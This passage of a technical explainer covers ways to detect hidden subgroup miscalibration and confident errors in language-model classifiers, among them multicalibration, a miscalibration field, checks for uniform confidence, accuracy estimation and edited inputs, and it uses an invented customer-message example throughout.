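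A calibrated group can hide smaller failing groups in the same way. Suppose the shop lowers the score of every thank-you message to 0.25. The group is then calibrated, but it still contains "Thank you for the quick refund" and "Thanks in advance for sorting out my refund, which is now three weeks late". Both messages have the same score, although the label COMPLAINT is wrong for the first and right for the second.

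Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stronger condition called multicalibration. It requires a model to be calibrated, within a small tolerance, in every group $G$ of a chosen collection $\mathcal{C}$:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s,\; x\in G) \approx s \quad \text{for every score } s \text{ and every } G \in \mathcal{C}$$

The groups can overlap. The collection can't include every possible subset of messages, because that would essentially require perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a small sample. A developer can choose a family of rules, such as all combinations of up to four attributes. If the attributes are words, the collection includes the group of messages that contain both "thank" and "refund". The developer must know in advance which attributes might matter, but doesn't need to know which combination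 fails.

Small groups need far more labelled data. In the simplest bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give, the required number of examples grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it grows with the inverse sixth power of the smallest group's share of the data, so halving that share multiplies the bound by 64. They also derive a better bound, and fewer examples than either bound requires may be enough in practice.

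A multicalibration algorithm finds the combination of group and score with the largest gap between score and observed accuracy, weighted by size, and shifts those scores to match the accuracy. It repeats this until all the gaps are small. In the shop's example, it would first move the scores of the thank-you messages from 0.95 to 0.25. The classifications still scored at 0.95 would then be right 98.7% of the time, so the second step would raise their scores to 0.987.

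Text doesn't come with ready-made groups, so Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, created them by clustering similar prompts and by having the language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. The shop could ask "Does the customer thank us?", but someone would have to think of that question. Some combinations of group and score contain very few labelled examples, so the shifts can fit noise. To reduce this, Detommaso and colleagues pool all scores above or below a given value when they estimate a gap.

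*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites earlier benchmark results in which standard calibration methods, such as isotonic regression, sometimes gave better multicalibration than setting aside part of the training data for a separate multicalibration step. Isotonic regression still cannot separate messages with equal scores. The comparison also matters less to a shop that uses a ready-made language model, because it has no training data to divide.

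Li and colleagues tried to avoid labelling examples from each new group. They trained a second model to predict, from 20 unlabelled examples of a group, how accurate the first model would be above each possible threshold. Its training data were 20,000 artificial mixtures of labelled subjects, such as 80% biology and 20% history. For LLaMA-65B on MMLU, thresholds from this model met a target of 90% accuracy on accepted answers in 89% of test mixtures, compared with 59% for thresholds based on the combined data. However, they accepted fewer answers, and the share of correct answers that scored above the threshold fell from 51% to 39%. The shop would still need labelled groups for training, and would have to separate the thank-you messages before it could use the result.

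### A miscalibration field

A method that doesn't need a list of groups would be more useful when nobody suspects the thank-you messages. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, propose estimating how far the score is off for each input. They define the miscalibration field as the expected difference between outcome and score at input $x$:

$$\delta(x) = E[Y - S \mid X=x]$$

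A negative value means the score is too high, and a positive value means it is too low. In the shop's example, the field is −0.700 on thank-you messages and +0.037 on the rest. The reliability diagram shows only their average at each score, which is zero.

A single labelled message gives little information about the field. At a score of 0.95, the difference $r = Y - S$ is 0.05 if the label is right and −0.95 if it is wrong, whatever the type of message. Averaging over similar messages removes most of this noise. Among the thank-you messages, 25% of the labels are right, so the average is 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × (−0.95) = −0.700.

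The method has to learn which messages count as similar. It starts from the language model's hidden state, a list of numbers that the network computes at the last token of the prompt. A small second network turns this list into a new one, $\phi(x)$, which serves as the position of the message in a space with 128 dimensions. The field at $x$ is then a weighted average of the differences for labelled messages nearby:

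$$\hat\delta(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,r_i}{\sum_i K(x,x_i)}, \qquad K(x,x_i) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The function $K$ is called a kernel. A message at the same position has a weight of 1, one at distance $\sigma$ has 0.37, and one at distance $2\sigma$ has 0.02.

Training adjusts the second network to make the average of $\hat\delta(x)^2$ as large as possible. If thank-you messages are mixed evenly with the rest, the differences cancel and this average is zero. If the network moves the two groups far apart, the average is 0.05 × 0.700² + 0.95 × 0.0368² = 0.0258, which equals the grouping loss.

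However, the network could score even higher by isolating every message. Each estimate would then equal that message's own difference, and the average square would be 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475, although the network would have learned nothing about new messages. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore add a penalty for points with too few neighbours. The total weight around message $i$ is $m_i = \sum_j K(x_i,x_j)$, and training minimizes

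$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat\delta(x_i)^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\max(0,\,m_{\min}-m_i)\right]^2$$

They set $m_{\min}$ to 20 and choose $\sigma$ and the penalty strength $\lambda$ by testing how well the estimated field corrects the scores on separate labelled data.

The penalty makes small groups harder to find. Each training batch has 1,024 examples, so a group must make up about 2% of the data for its members alone to provide a weight of 20. The shop's thank-you messages, at 5%, would be common enough. A group at 0.5% would have only about five members in each batch, and the penalty would push the network to place them near other messages.

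### Correcting scores locally

Adding the estimated field to the score would give 0.25 for thank-you messages and 0.987 for the rest. But simple addition can also produce impossible values, such as 0.98 + 0.05 = 1.03. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore use a correction that always stays between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde S = \begin{cases} S - S\tanh(\alpha|\hat\delta|) & \text{if } \hat\delta < 0\\ S + (1-S)\tanh(\alpha|\hat\delta|) & \text{if } \hat\delta \ge 0\end{cases}$$

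The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1, and the developer chooses $\alpha$ on labelled data. With $\alpha = 1.35$, confidence on the thank-you messages falls from 0.95 to 0.25, so they would now go to staff under a threshold of 0.90. The same $\alpha$ raises confidence on the other messages only to 0.952, well below their accuracy of 98.7%. The formula can correct severe overconfidence while leaving mild underconfidence almost unchanged.

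### What the tests found

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar first tested the method on artificial data where they knew the true field. They generated 10,000 points in three clusters and shifted the log-odds of a positive outcome by −1, 0 or +1, depending on the cluster. At a score of 0.50, the true probabilities were therefore 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73. The overall reliability diagram still looked nearly perfect. They did not give the method the cluster labels, but its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true field on held-out points.

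In a second test, the field varied smoothly in waves. The method did worst when the waves were both weak and closely spaced. For the weakest waves, the automatically chosen settings could also give a correlation up to 0.56 lower than the best available settings.

They then tested 12 base models from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families on four benchmarks: MMLU, MMLU-Pro, MedMCQA (multiple-choice medical questions) and HH-RLHF, in which the model predicts which of two chatbot responses a person preferred. For each of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, they compared the test examples whose estimated field was below −0.05 with those whose estimated field was above +0.05, and selected the worse-calibrated region. The table shows how much that region's calibration error exceeded the error for the whole test set, using a version of ECE that replaces bins with smooth averages.

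| Model | HH-RLHF | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.132 | 0.069 | 0.066 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.106 | 0.124 | 0.015 | 0.064 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.004 |

The excess was at least 0.06 in 18 of the 48 combinations, and in those the worst region contained 41% of the test examples on average. In 13 combinations it was below 0.01, so the method found little or no hidden structure. Qwen3-8B had a large excess on HH-RLHF and almost none on MedMCQA, so a developer can't assume that a public benchmark result applies to a shop's inbox.

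Searching for a bad region can produce an apparent excess even when the method has learned nothing real. To test for this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the training labels and repeated the whole procedure 20 times for each of six combinations. The excess was larger with the real labels in all six. But for Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF, it was 0.135 with real labels and 0.063 with shuffled ones, which also exceeds the cutoff of 0.06. Some of the 18 large values may therefore partly reflect the search.

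Averaged over the models, local correction reduced calibration error in both the overconfident and underconfident regions. Isotonic regression and temperature scaling improved calibration on the full test sets, but often made it worse on examples that were already well calibrated. This comparison is somewhat biased toward local correction, because the same estimated field defined the regions and supplied the corrections.

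### What the method needs

The method needs many labelled examples. The four datasets ranged from about 12,000 examples (MMLU-Pro) to 193,000 (MedMCQA), split 80% for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for testing. MMLU-Pro had only about 1,200 test examples, and its 95% confidence interval for the excess error reached zero for 8 of the 12 models. A shop with 10,000 labelled messages would face similar uncertainty.

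It also requires the model's hidden states, which in practice means running an open model. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested only base models, partly because base models' scores are more widely spread than chat models' scores. The results may not hold for a chat model that scores nearly every message above 0.95.

The output is a number for each message and doesn't describe the group. Someone at the shop would have to read the messages with the most negative values to notice that they all contain thanks for a refund. On MMLU-Pro, the regions included questions from different school subjects, so a list of subjects would not have revealed them.

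## Does unusually uniform confidence on a subgroup point to systematic error?

A miscalibration field requires thousands of labelled messages and access to the model's hidden states. A team that has only logprobs might more simply look for groups of messages whose scores are high and nearly identical. Some messages are harder to classify than others, so their scores should differ. If every message that mentions a refund scores about 0.95, whether the customer is furious or delighted, the word "refund" may be determining the classification of all of them.

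As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested this check on language-model classifiers, so its error rates are unknown. There are good reasons to expect many false alarms.

### What a shared cue does to the scores

The check uses log-odds, which for two labels are the difference between their logprobs. In the simple odds calculation for the refund messages, each clue adds a fixed amount to this difference, and "refund" adds 4.04. A clue shared by every message in a group therefore raises the group's mean log-odds without changing their spread.

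A narrow band of probabilities near 1 may mean only that the scores are high, because the same difference in log-odds produces a smaller difference in probability there. For example, two messages with log-odds of 1 and 3 have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.95. If a shared cue adds 4 to both log-odds, the probabilities become 0.993 and 0.999. The difference in probability shrinks from 0.22 to 0.006, while the difference in log-odds is still 2.

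A narrow band in log-odds is more informative because it means the rest of each message hardly affects the score. The model may be giving other words less weight once it has read "refund", as the shop suspects, or the messages may all say the same thing.

### The procedure

1. Divide the messages into groups by metadata (such as the product or the web form), by topic, or by clustering similar texts.
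2. Convert each label confidence $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. For each group, compute the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds, the share of messages scoring above 0.99, and the share that received each label.
4. Compare the group with messages from outside it that received the same label and have similar lengths.
5. Use a permutation test to see whether chance could explain the difference, and correct for the number of groups.

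Clustering is the least predictable way to form groups. *SEAL* (2022), an interactive tool for analyzing errors in text classifiers, finds errors using the model's loss, which requires labels, and then clusters them using the model's embeddings (its numerical representations of the texts). Without labels, the shop would have to cluster the whole inbox, and the misclassified messages might be scattered across several clusters.

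The conversion to log-odds fails when the interface doesn't return the other label. *MoVa* (2025), a study of classifying moral values in text, sets the confidence to 1.0 in such cases, which makes the log-odds infinite and leaves the group with no usable mean or standard deviation. A missing token can't be more probable than the least probable token returned, so the log-odds still have a lower bound. If COMPLAINT has a probability of 0.95 and the last of 20 returned tokens has 0.0001, the log-odds are at least ln(9,500), or 9.2. The median and interquartile range are better suited to such lower bounds than the mean and standard deviation.

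Matching on label and length matters because a model may score one label higher than the other throughout the inbox, and because scores may vary less on short messages, which contain fewer clues. Without matching, the check could flag a group merely because its messages are short.

A permutation test measures how often a random regrouping of the same scores would look as uniform as the real group. Four thank-you messages might have log-odds of 2.8, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, and four matched messages 0.9, 2.2, 3.7 and 5.0. Subtracting each group's median, which is 2.95 for both, ensures that the test compares only their spreads. The thank-you scores then have a mean absolute value of 0.10. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight values, and every other choice has a larger mean, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. Real groups have too many combinations to list, so a program shuffles the scores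 a few thousand times instead.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) applies a permutation test to first-token logprobs to detect when a provider has changed a model. The test was sensitive enough to pick up a single step of fine-tuning. With a test this sensitive, large groups in the shop's data could have tiny p-values for differences too small to matter, so it makes sense to also require a minimum difference in spread.

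If the shop tests 40 groups at a significance level of 0.05, about two will be flagged by chance alone. The simplest correction divides the level by the number of groups, which gives 0.00125. Even a perfect correction only controls false flags caused by random variation, so the check can still flag groups whose confidence really is uniform but whose labels are correct.

### A worked example

The invented table below covers four groups. The log-odds and the shares above 0.99 are for messages that the model labelled COMPLAINT.

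| Group | Messages | Labelled COMPLAINT | Mean log-odds | Standard deviation | Same, matched messages | Above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks for a refund | 200 | 98% | 2.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0% |
| Parcel never arrived | 300 | 99% | 5.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 98% |
| Damaged product | 400 | 90% | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 23% |
| Question about a return | 300 | 35% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0% |

Two groups have a much smaller spread than their matched messages. With 1,999 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/2,000, or 0.0005. If both groups have that p-value, they fall below the corrected threshold of 0.05/4 = 0.0125, and the check flags them.

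Only the flag on the thank-you messages is useful, because the model makes a systematic error on that group. Customers whose parcels never arrived are nearly all complaining, so the model classifies them correctly and its high confidence is justified. The spread of confidence picks out the thank-you messages, whereas the share above 0.99 would have flagged only the parcel messages.

### Why the scores can't settle it

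More data or a better statistic would not remove this ambiguity. Suppose two shops receive the same 200 thank-you messages and use the same model with the same prompt, which names the two labels but doesn't define them. The first shop counts any message about a refund as a complaint, because something must have gone wrong with the order. The second counts only messages from customers who still want something put right. The logprobs are identical, but the COMPLAINT labels are all correct for the first shop and mostly wrong for the second. Any check that uses only the messages and their scores must give the same result for both shops, so it will be wrong for at least one of them.

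Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a more general version in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They show that even someone with perfect knowledge of the old labelled data and the new inputs cannot determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs without a further assumption that fixes how likely each label is for each input.

A small example shows how much depends on the assumption. Half of last year's labelled messages were complaints, and "refund" appeared in 60% of complaints and 10% of other messages. A classifier that labels a message COMPLAINT whenever it contains "refund" was right 75% of the time. This year, "refund" appears in half of all messages.

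- If the word still means what it did, 85.7% of messages with "refund" are complaints and 69.2% of messages without it are not. The accuracy is 0.5 × 0.857 + 0.5 × 0.692 = 77%.
- If complaints and other messages still read as they did but complaints have become more common, complaints must now make up 80% of the inbox. The accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 66%.

Both explanations fit the same data, so telling them apart requires outside information, such as a sample of true labels, a written definition, or a record of which customers wrote again.

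The same limit applies to image classifiers. The method in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) generates pictures of rare subgroups and looks for those that a classifier gets wrong. Sometimes the picture doesn't show the intended object, so the apparent error is a false alarm. Reliably telling false alarms from real errors requires a person or some other source of true labels.

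### What a flag is worth

A flag can still be useful if it is more common in faulty groups than in sound ones. Suppose 5% of groups are faulty, and the check flags 80% of the faulty groups and 20% of the sound ones. Among 1,000 groups, it flags 40 of the 50 faulty ones and 190 of the 950 sound ones, so only 40 of the 230 flagged groups, or about 17%, are faulty.

This is still better than choosing groups at random. Staff would have to read messages from about six flagged groups to find a faulty one, compared with 20 random groups. Ten faulty groups would remain among the 770 unflagged ones.

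The 80% and 20% are only illustrations, and the result depends heavily on them. If half of the sound groups had uniform scores, only 8% of flagged groups would be faulty. If 20% of sound groups and 10% of faulty ones had uniform scores, the figure would be 2.6%, and a flagged group would be less likely to be faulty than a group picked at random.

That last case is a real possibility, because high-scoring answers are usually right. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) reports that average token logprob predicted correctness at least as well as classifiers trained for that purpose, and much better when the kind of query changed. The better a score predicts correctness, the more of the high-scoring groups will be classified correctly.

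The closest experimental evidence comes from images. Su and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on unseen subtypes and found an accuracy of 5.3% on big cats, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.806, and 96.0% on dogs, with an ECE of 0.022. Average confidence can differ from accuracy by no more than the ECE, so it was at most 0.86 on the big cats and at least 0.94 on the dogs. Choosing the more confident of the two groups would therefore have picked the dogs and missed the big cats, which the network nearly always misclassified.

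Su and colleagues also looked for warning signs in the network's results on familiar subtypes. Neither its confidence margin nor the dispersion of its internal features helped predict which category would fail on unseen subtypes. The number of subtypes in the training data, which was three for big cats and 117 for dogs, did help. Across the 25 categories, the network tended to be more overconfident where it had seen fewer subtypes (rank correlation −0.82). A shop that trained its own classifier could count the kinds of message in its training data, but users of a ready-made language model usually can't. Su and colleagues did not measure the spread of scores within a failing group, and they note that nobody has tested whether language models show the same overconfidence.

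### Other causes of uniform scores

Confidence can also be uniform for reasons other than a misleading cue or an easy task. If the model states its answer in a reasoning trace before giving the label, the probability of every label can rise close to 1, so checking for uniform confidence makes more sense when the model gives labels directly.

Duplicated text can also make confidence unusually uniform. If 150 customers use the same web form, which fills in "My parcel has not arrived" for them, their messages will get nearly the same confidence score. The permutation test treats these messages as 150 independent pieces of evidence, although they amount to one. The shop should count each template once before running any test.

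Verbal confidence is too coarse for this check, because the members of a small group would often share a single value by chance. Merdjanovska and colleagues found this bunching of values with reasoning on or off, and when they asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 9. Token probabilities are rarely identical, except where a rule like the one in *MoVa* sets them to 1.0.

A score may also look uniform on one group because it barely varies across the whole inbox. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tests ten ways of measuring confidence on 11 language models and finds that most of the scores hardly change when the meaning of an answer changes. Comparing each group with matched messages guards against mistaking this for a problem specific to that group, since a score that is flat everywhere will be flat on the matched messages too.

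### Faulty groups that the check misses

A misleading cue can raise scores without making them more uniform. In the earlier example of a web form headed "Complaints and returns", the heading multiplied the odds of COMPLAINT by 20. This adds 3.0 to the log-odds of every message sent through the form, so the mean log-odds rises but the spread stays the same. A test of the mean would detect the rise, but genuine complaints also have a high mean.

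The check also misses faulty messages inside a larger group. Suppose the shop groups messages by topic, and its 1,000 refund messages include the 200 thank-you notes. The notes have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the other 800 messages have the same mean and a standard deviation of 1.5. The combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.2\times0.4^2+0.8\times1.5^2}=1.35$, only 10% below that of the other messages. The shop would have to separate the thank-you notes first to see the problem clearly.

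Confidence scores may not be uniform when errors come from applying the labelling rule differently than intended. If a model labels every message about a faulty product as a complaint, some of those messages still fit that label more clearly than others, so its scores vary as they would on a subgroup it classifies correctly.

### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled scores

Researchers have also tested whether confidence scores on unlabelled data can be used to estimate a classifier's accuracy on that data. The simplest estimate is the average confidence, which is right if the scores are calibrated on the new data. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average, so this estimate will tend to be too high.

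Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, correct for a model's usual overconfidence. Their method, difference of confidences, starts from the accuracy on labelled data and subtracts the drop in average confidence $\bar c$:

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{new}} = \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - (\bar c_{\text{old}} - \bar c_{\text{new}})$$

This assumes that the model is as overconfident on the new data as on the old. Another method uses artificially damaged images to learn how much accuracy falls for a given fall in confidence.

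Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence, a method that uses labelled data to choose a threshold so that the share of scores below it equals the error rate. The method then estimates the error rate on new data as the share of new scores below the same threshold. It assumes only that the two shares stay equal, not that each low score is an error.

The table applies all three to the shop's thank-you messages. Suppose that on older labelled messages the model was right 90% of the time, its average confidence was 0.94, and 10% of its scores were below 0.80. The thank-you messages all score close to 0.95, and the model classifies 25% of them correctly.

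| Method | Estimated accuracy | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 95% | Scores are calibrated in this group |
| Difference of confidences | 91% | Overconfidence is the same as in the labelled data |
| Average thresholded confidence | 100% | Errors are as common as scores below 0.80 |

All three methods treat high scores as a sign of high accuracy, whereas the uniformity check treats uniformly high scores as a possible sign of systematic error. The thresholded estimate has the largest error because no thank-you message scores below 0.80.

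### When the threshold survives a misleading cue

Garg and colleagues show that their method can work even when a classifier relies on a misleading cue. In their toy model, every input has genuine evidence for the right label and a cue that points toward or away from that label. For example, the genuine evidence might add between 1 and 13 to the log-odds of the right label, with all values equally likely, while the cue adds or subtracts 4.

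When the cue points the wrong way, the log-odds of the right label range from −3 to 9, and the classifier is wrong when they are negative, which is a quarter of the time. A quarter of these inputs also fall below a threshold of 1.5 on the log-odds of the chosen label (a confidence of 0.82), because their log-odds for the right label are between −1.5 and 1.5. When the cue points the right way, the classifier is right on every input and its confidence is always above the threshold. The estimate is therefore correct however often the cue misleads.

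The method of Garg and colleagues depends on the new data having the same range of genuine evidence. Suppose that, in one group, a misleading cue contributes −4 to the log-odds of the right label and genuine evidence contributes only 1 to 2.5. The log-odds then range from −3 to −1.5, so every answer is wrong, with confidence between 0.82 and 0.95. None of the scores is below the threshold, so the estimated accuracy is 100%. Garg and colleagues note that their method can overestimate accuracy when the range of genuine evidence shrinks, and a subgroup of confident errors is an extreme case.

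### How the estimates did in tests

Guillory and colleagues tested 12 image networks on photos and drawings from new sources. As an estimate of accuracy, average confidence was off by a mean of 9.2 percentage points, the simple difference of confidences by 7.2, and the version that learned from damaged images by 5.0. The test most like a group of confident errors was ImageNet-A, a set of natural photos chosen because they mislead classifiers. On that set, the learned version was off by 38.9 points.

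Garg and colleagues compared the methods on more kinds of data. The table gives the average error in percentage points, after temperature scaling on the original data. The tests of living things and objects use images of subtypes that were either in the training data or new. The last two rows use DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned as a classifier.

| Test | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Average thresholded confidence |
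|---|---|---|---|
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Objects, familiar subtypes | 16.1 | 15.6 | 10.3 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.1 |

The thresholded method did best in every row, but all three methods did much worse on new subtypes. The good result on Amazon reviews is for whole sets of reviews, which could still contain a failing group.

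The threshold did less well with prompted language models. In *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023) tested two OPT and two LLaMA models on question-answering datasets. Average thresholded confidence was off by 20 to 38 points, while average confidence was off by 5 to 13 on the multiple-choice sets. This may be partly because they took thresholds from other datasets, whereas Garg and colleagues kept to one task at a time.

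Fu, Ye and colleagues then trained a small model to predict a language model's accuracy from the whole distribution of its confidence scores, summarized as 20 or 100 percentiles. They trained it on other datasets where they knew the language model's accuracy. On average, its estimates were as good as those from labelling 40 examples of each new task. It beat the simpler methods in 8 of 12 settings, but no method was reliable in all 12.

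This is the closest published method to the uniformity check, because percentiles describe the spread of the scores as well as their level. A model trained this way could learn from data whether a narrow band of high scores usually means right or wrong answers. But Fu, Ye and colleagues estimated accuracy for whole datasets, and their four models are several generations old. To try this on its inbox, the shop would need labels for many groups, including some that the classifier often gets wrong.

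## Can resampling, edited inputs or a second model expose a confident error?

Uniform scores on the thank-you messages can raise a suspicion but can't confirm it on their own. To test it, the shop has to sample the answer again, edit the message or the prompt, or give the same message to another model, and see whether the label changes.

### Drawing the answer again

Resampling runs the same message several times at a temperature above 0. If the labels differ, the model's answer is unstable and the message should go to staff. But when the model gives its label immediately, resampling at a temperature of 1 only estimates the label's token probability. A label with a probability of 0.95 has a 60% chance of appearing in all ten runs, so ten calls estimate that probability less precisely than the logprob from a single call. Resampling is more useful when the interface returns no logprobs, or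 when the model reasons first and each run generates a new reasoning trace.

Resampling can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's answer at a temperature of 0 is wrong and 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5 all have the same meaning as that answer. The low temperature makes repetition likely because it doubles the log-odds. A label with a probability of 0.95 at a temperature of 1 rises to 0.997, and 15 samples then all agree 96% of the time, so nearly every misclassified thank-you message would count as a self-consistent error. If the samples were drawn at a temperature of 1, only 46% would count.

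Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors on science and trivia questions, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If this continues in newer models, resampling will catch a shrinking share of their errors.

They then tested four kinds of detector on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters:

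- The token probability is the average logprob of the whole answer.
- P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when someone asks whether its answer is right.
- Semantic entropy measures how widely the meanings of ten samples are spread.
- A probe is a small network trained on labelled answers to predict errors from the model's hidden states.

The table gives AUROCs for separating correct answers from each kind of error, averaged over the four models and two sets of questions.

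| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.754 | 0.563 |
| P(True) | 0.788 | 0.664 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.463 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.886 | 0.749 |
| The same, with a second model's hidden states | 0.922 | 0.828 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.909 | 0.807 |
| The same, with a second model's hidden states | 0.937 | 0.864 |

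Semantic entropy did poorly largely by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected errors with no variation in meaning. The result for token probability is more informative, since the definition doesn't force it so close to chance. That result is also discouraging for the shop, although a logprob averaged over a written answer differs from a label confidence.

Tan and colleagues pass the question and the first model's answer through the second model and train another probe on its hidden states. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes' outputs. This takes one pass through the second model and no new samples, but it requires labelled answers and access to both models' hidden states.

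Part of the gain may come from using a stronger model. For Qwen2.5-7B on the science questions, the AUROC on self-consistent errors was 0.825 with its own probe, 0.845 when a small Llama model was added and 0.879 with Llama 3.1 70B instead. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weighting gave the 7B model's probe no weight and reached 0.869.

Drawing more samples does not solve the problem. If samples have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, $n$ of them carry about as much information as

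$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated samples from one model. Ten samples are then worth between 1.7 and 1.03 independent ones.

A developer can also reword the instructions between runs. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, separates methods that resample the answer from methods that paraphrase the question. Paraphrasing can reveal an answer that depends on the wording of the prompt, but it doesn't expose every error. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes an error that two versions of Llama 3 8B make on a medical test. The chat version repeats it under every prompt, while the base version's answer varies.

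In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) finds that models that applied concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes. The association held after controlling for benchmark performance.

### Editing the message

An edit can test whether a particular word causes the label. The shop suspects "refund", so it writes one version of a message that drops the word and keeps the meaning, and another that keeps the word and changes the meaning. The scores below are invented, and the first two come from the earlier odds calculation.

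| Message | Correct label | Log-odds of COMPLAINT | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thank you for the quick refund on my kettle" | OTHER | 2.94 | 0.95 |
| "Thank you for returning my money for the kettle so quickly" | OTHER | −1.10 | 0.25 |
| "Thank you, but the refund on my kettle has not arrived" | COMPLAINT | 3.20 | 0.96 |

Dropping the word lowers the log-odds by 4.04, although the meaning stays the same. Changing the message from thanks to a complaint raises them by only 0.26. The model's output depends on the word and hardly at all on what the customer means.

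The rewording also proves, without any labelled data, that the model made an error. The first two messages mean the same thing, so they should get the same label under any definition of a complaint that depends on meaning. The model gives them different labels, so one must be wrong, though staff still have to decide which.

The shop should compare log-odds here too, not just labels. If a furious message about a refund has log-odds of 5.60, dropping the word lowers them by the same 4.04, to 1.56, but the label doesn't change.

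Any edit can move the score a little, so the shop also needs a control, such as changing "kettle" to "toaster". It should also try several rewordings, because a phrase like "returning my money" may have appeared mostly in complaints too. Then the score would stay high and the shop would wrongly conclude that "refund" doesn't matter. Thirty messages in four versions each require only 120 calls, so most of the work is writing the edits.

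A language model can write the edited inputs, but someone should check them. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) includes a prompt with a list of the concepts in a text, the one to change, an instruction to leave the others alone, and a final question about whether the edited text is still coherent. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), human annotators judged that 90.2% of the edits meant to make a research paper unsound did so, and that 79.4% were minimal. Short customer messages should be easier to edit than research papers.

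### What edited inputs have revealed

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) uses edited inputs to test four current models as hate speech classifiers. The inputs come from 421 sentence templates in HateCheck, a published test set. Each template has seven versions with the same correct label, differing only in the group they mention, such as women, Muslims or immigrants.

All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and non-hateful statements) above 0.95. Yet changing only the targeted group changed the label on 10.5% of the hateful templates for Hy4 Preview, 6.2% for DeepSeek Flash, 2.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.9% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. For example, it labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as not hateful,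 but labelled the same sentence about trans people as hateful.

Wang and Song recorded verbal confidence, not logprobs, and it did not reveal this problem. They found no systematic difference between groups in the average confidence of wrong answers, and 84% of MiniMax's errors had a confidence of at least 0.9. Adding a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic reduced Hy4's gap only to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance.

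The matched versions also showed that GLM's higher false-alarm rate on statements about Black people was mostly an artefact of differences in the statements tested for each group. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group, but on identical templates the excess was only 3.6 points. Many of the other false alarms were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. A shop that compares error rates between thank-you messages and the rest of its inbox could be misled in the same way, because the messages differ in more than one word.

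Wang and Song also tested the models on 2,438 film reviews that workers had edited just enough to reverse the sentiment. The models were right on 78% to 90% of the reviews edited from negative to positive, compared with 94% to 98% of the other reviews. For those of these edited reviews that all four models got wrong, their explanations mentioned leftover negativity or sarcasm, so some edits may not have fully reversed the meaning.

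Such tests often report the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right, but this share adds almost nothing to the two separate accuracies. DeepSeek was right on 95.5% of the original reviews and 92.0% of the edited ones. If its errors on the two versions were independent, it would get both right in 87.9% of pairs, and it actually did so in 87.7%. The shop should therefore report the effect of each kind of edit separately.

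Editing an input tests only for causes of error that someone has thought of. It also doesn't reveal when the model applies a labelling rule differently from the shop. A model that counts every product fault as a complaint will pass the rewording test even when its label is wrong by the shop's definition.

### Blank inputs, reordered options and renamed labels

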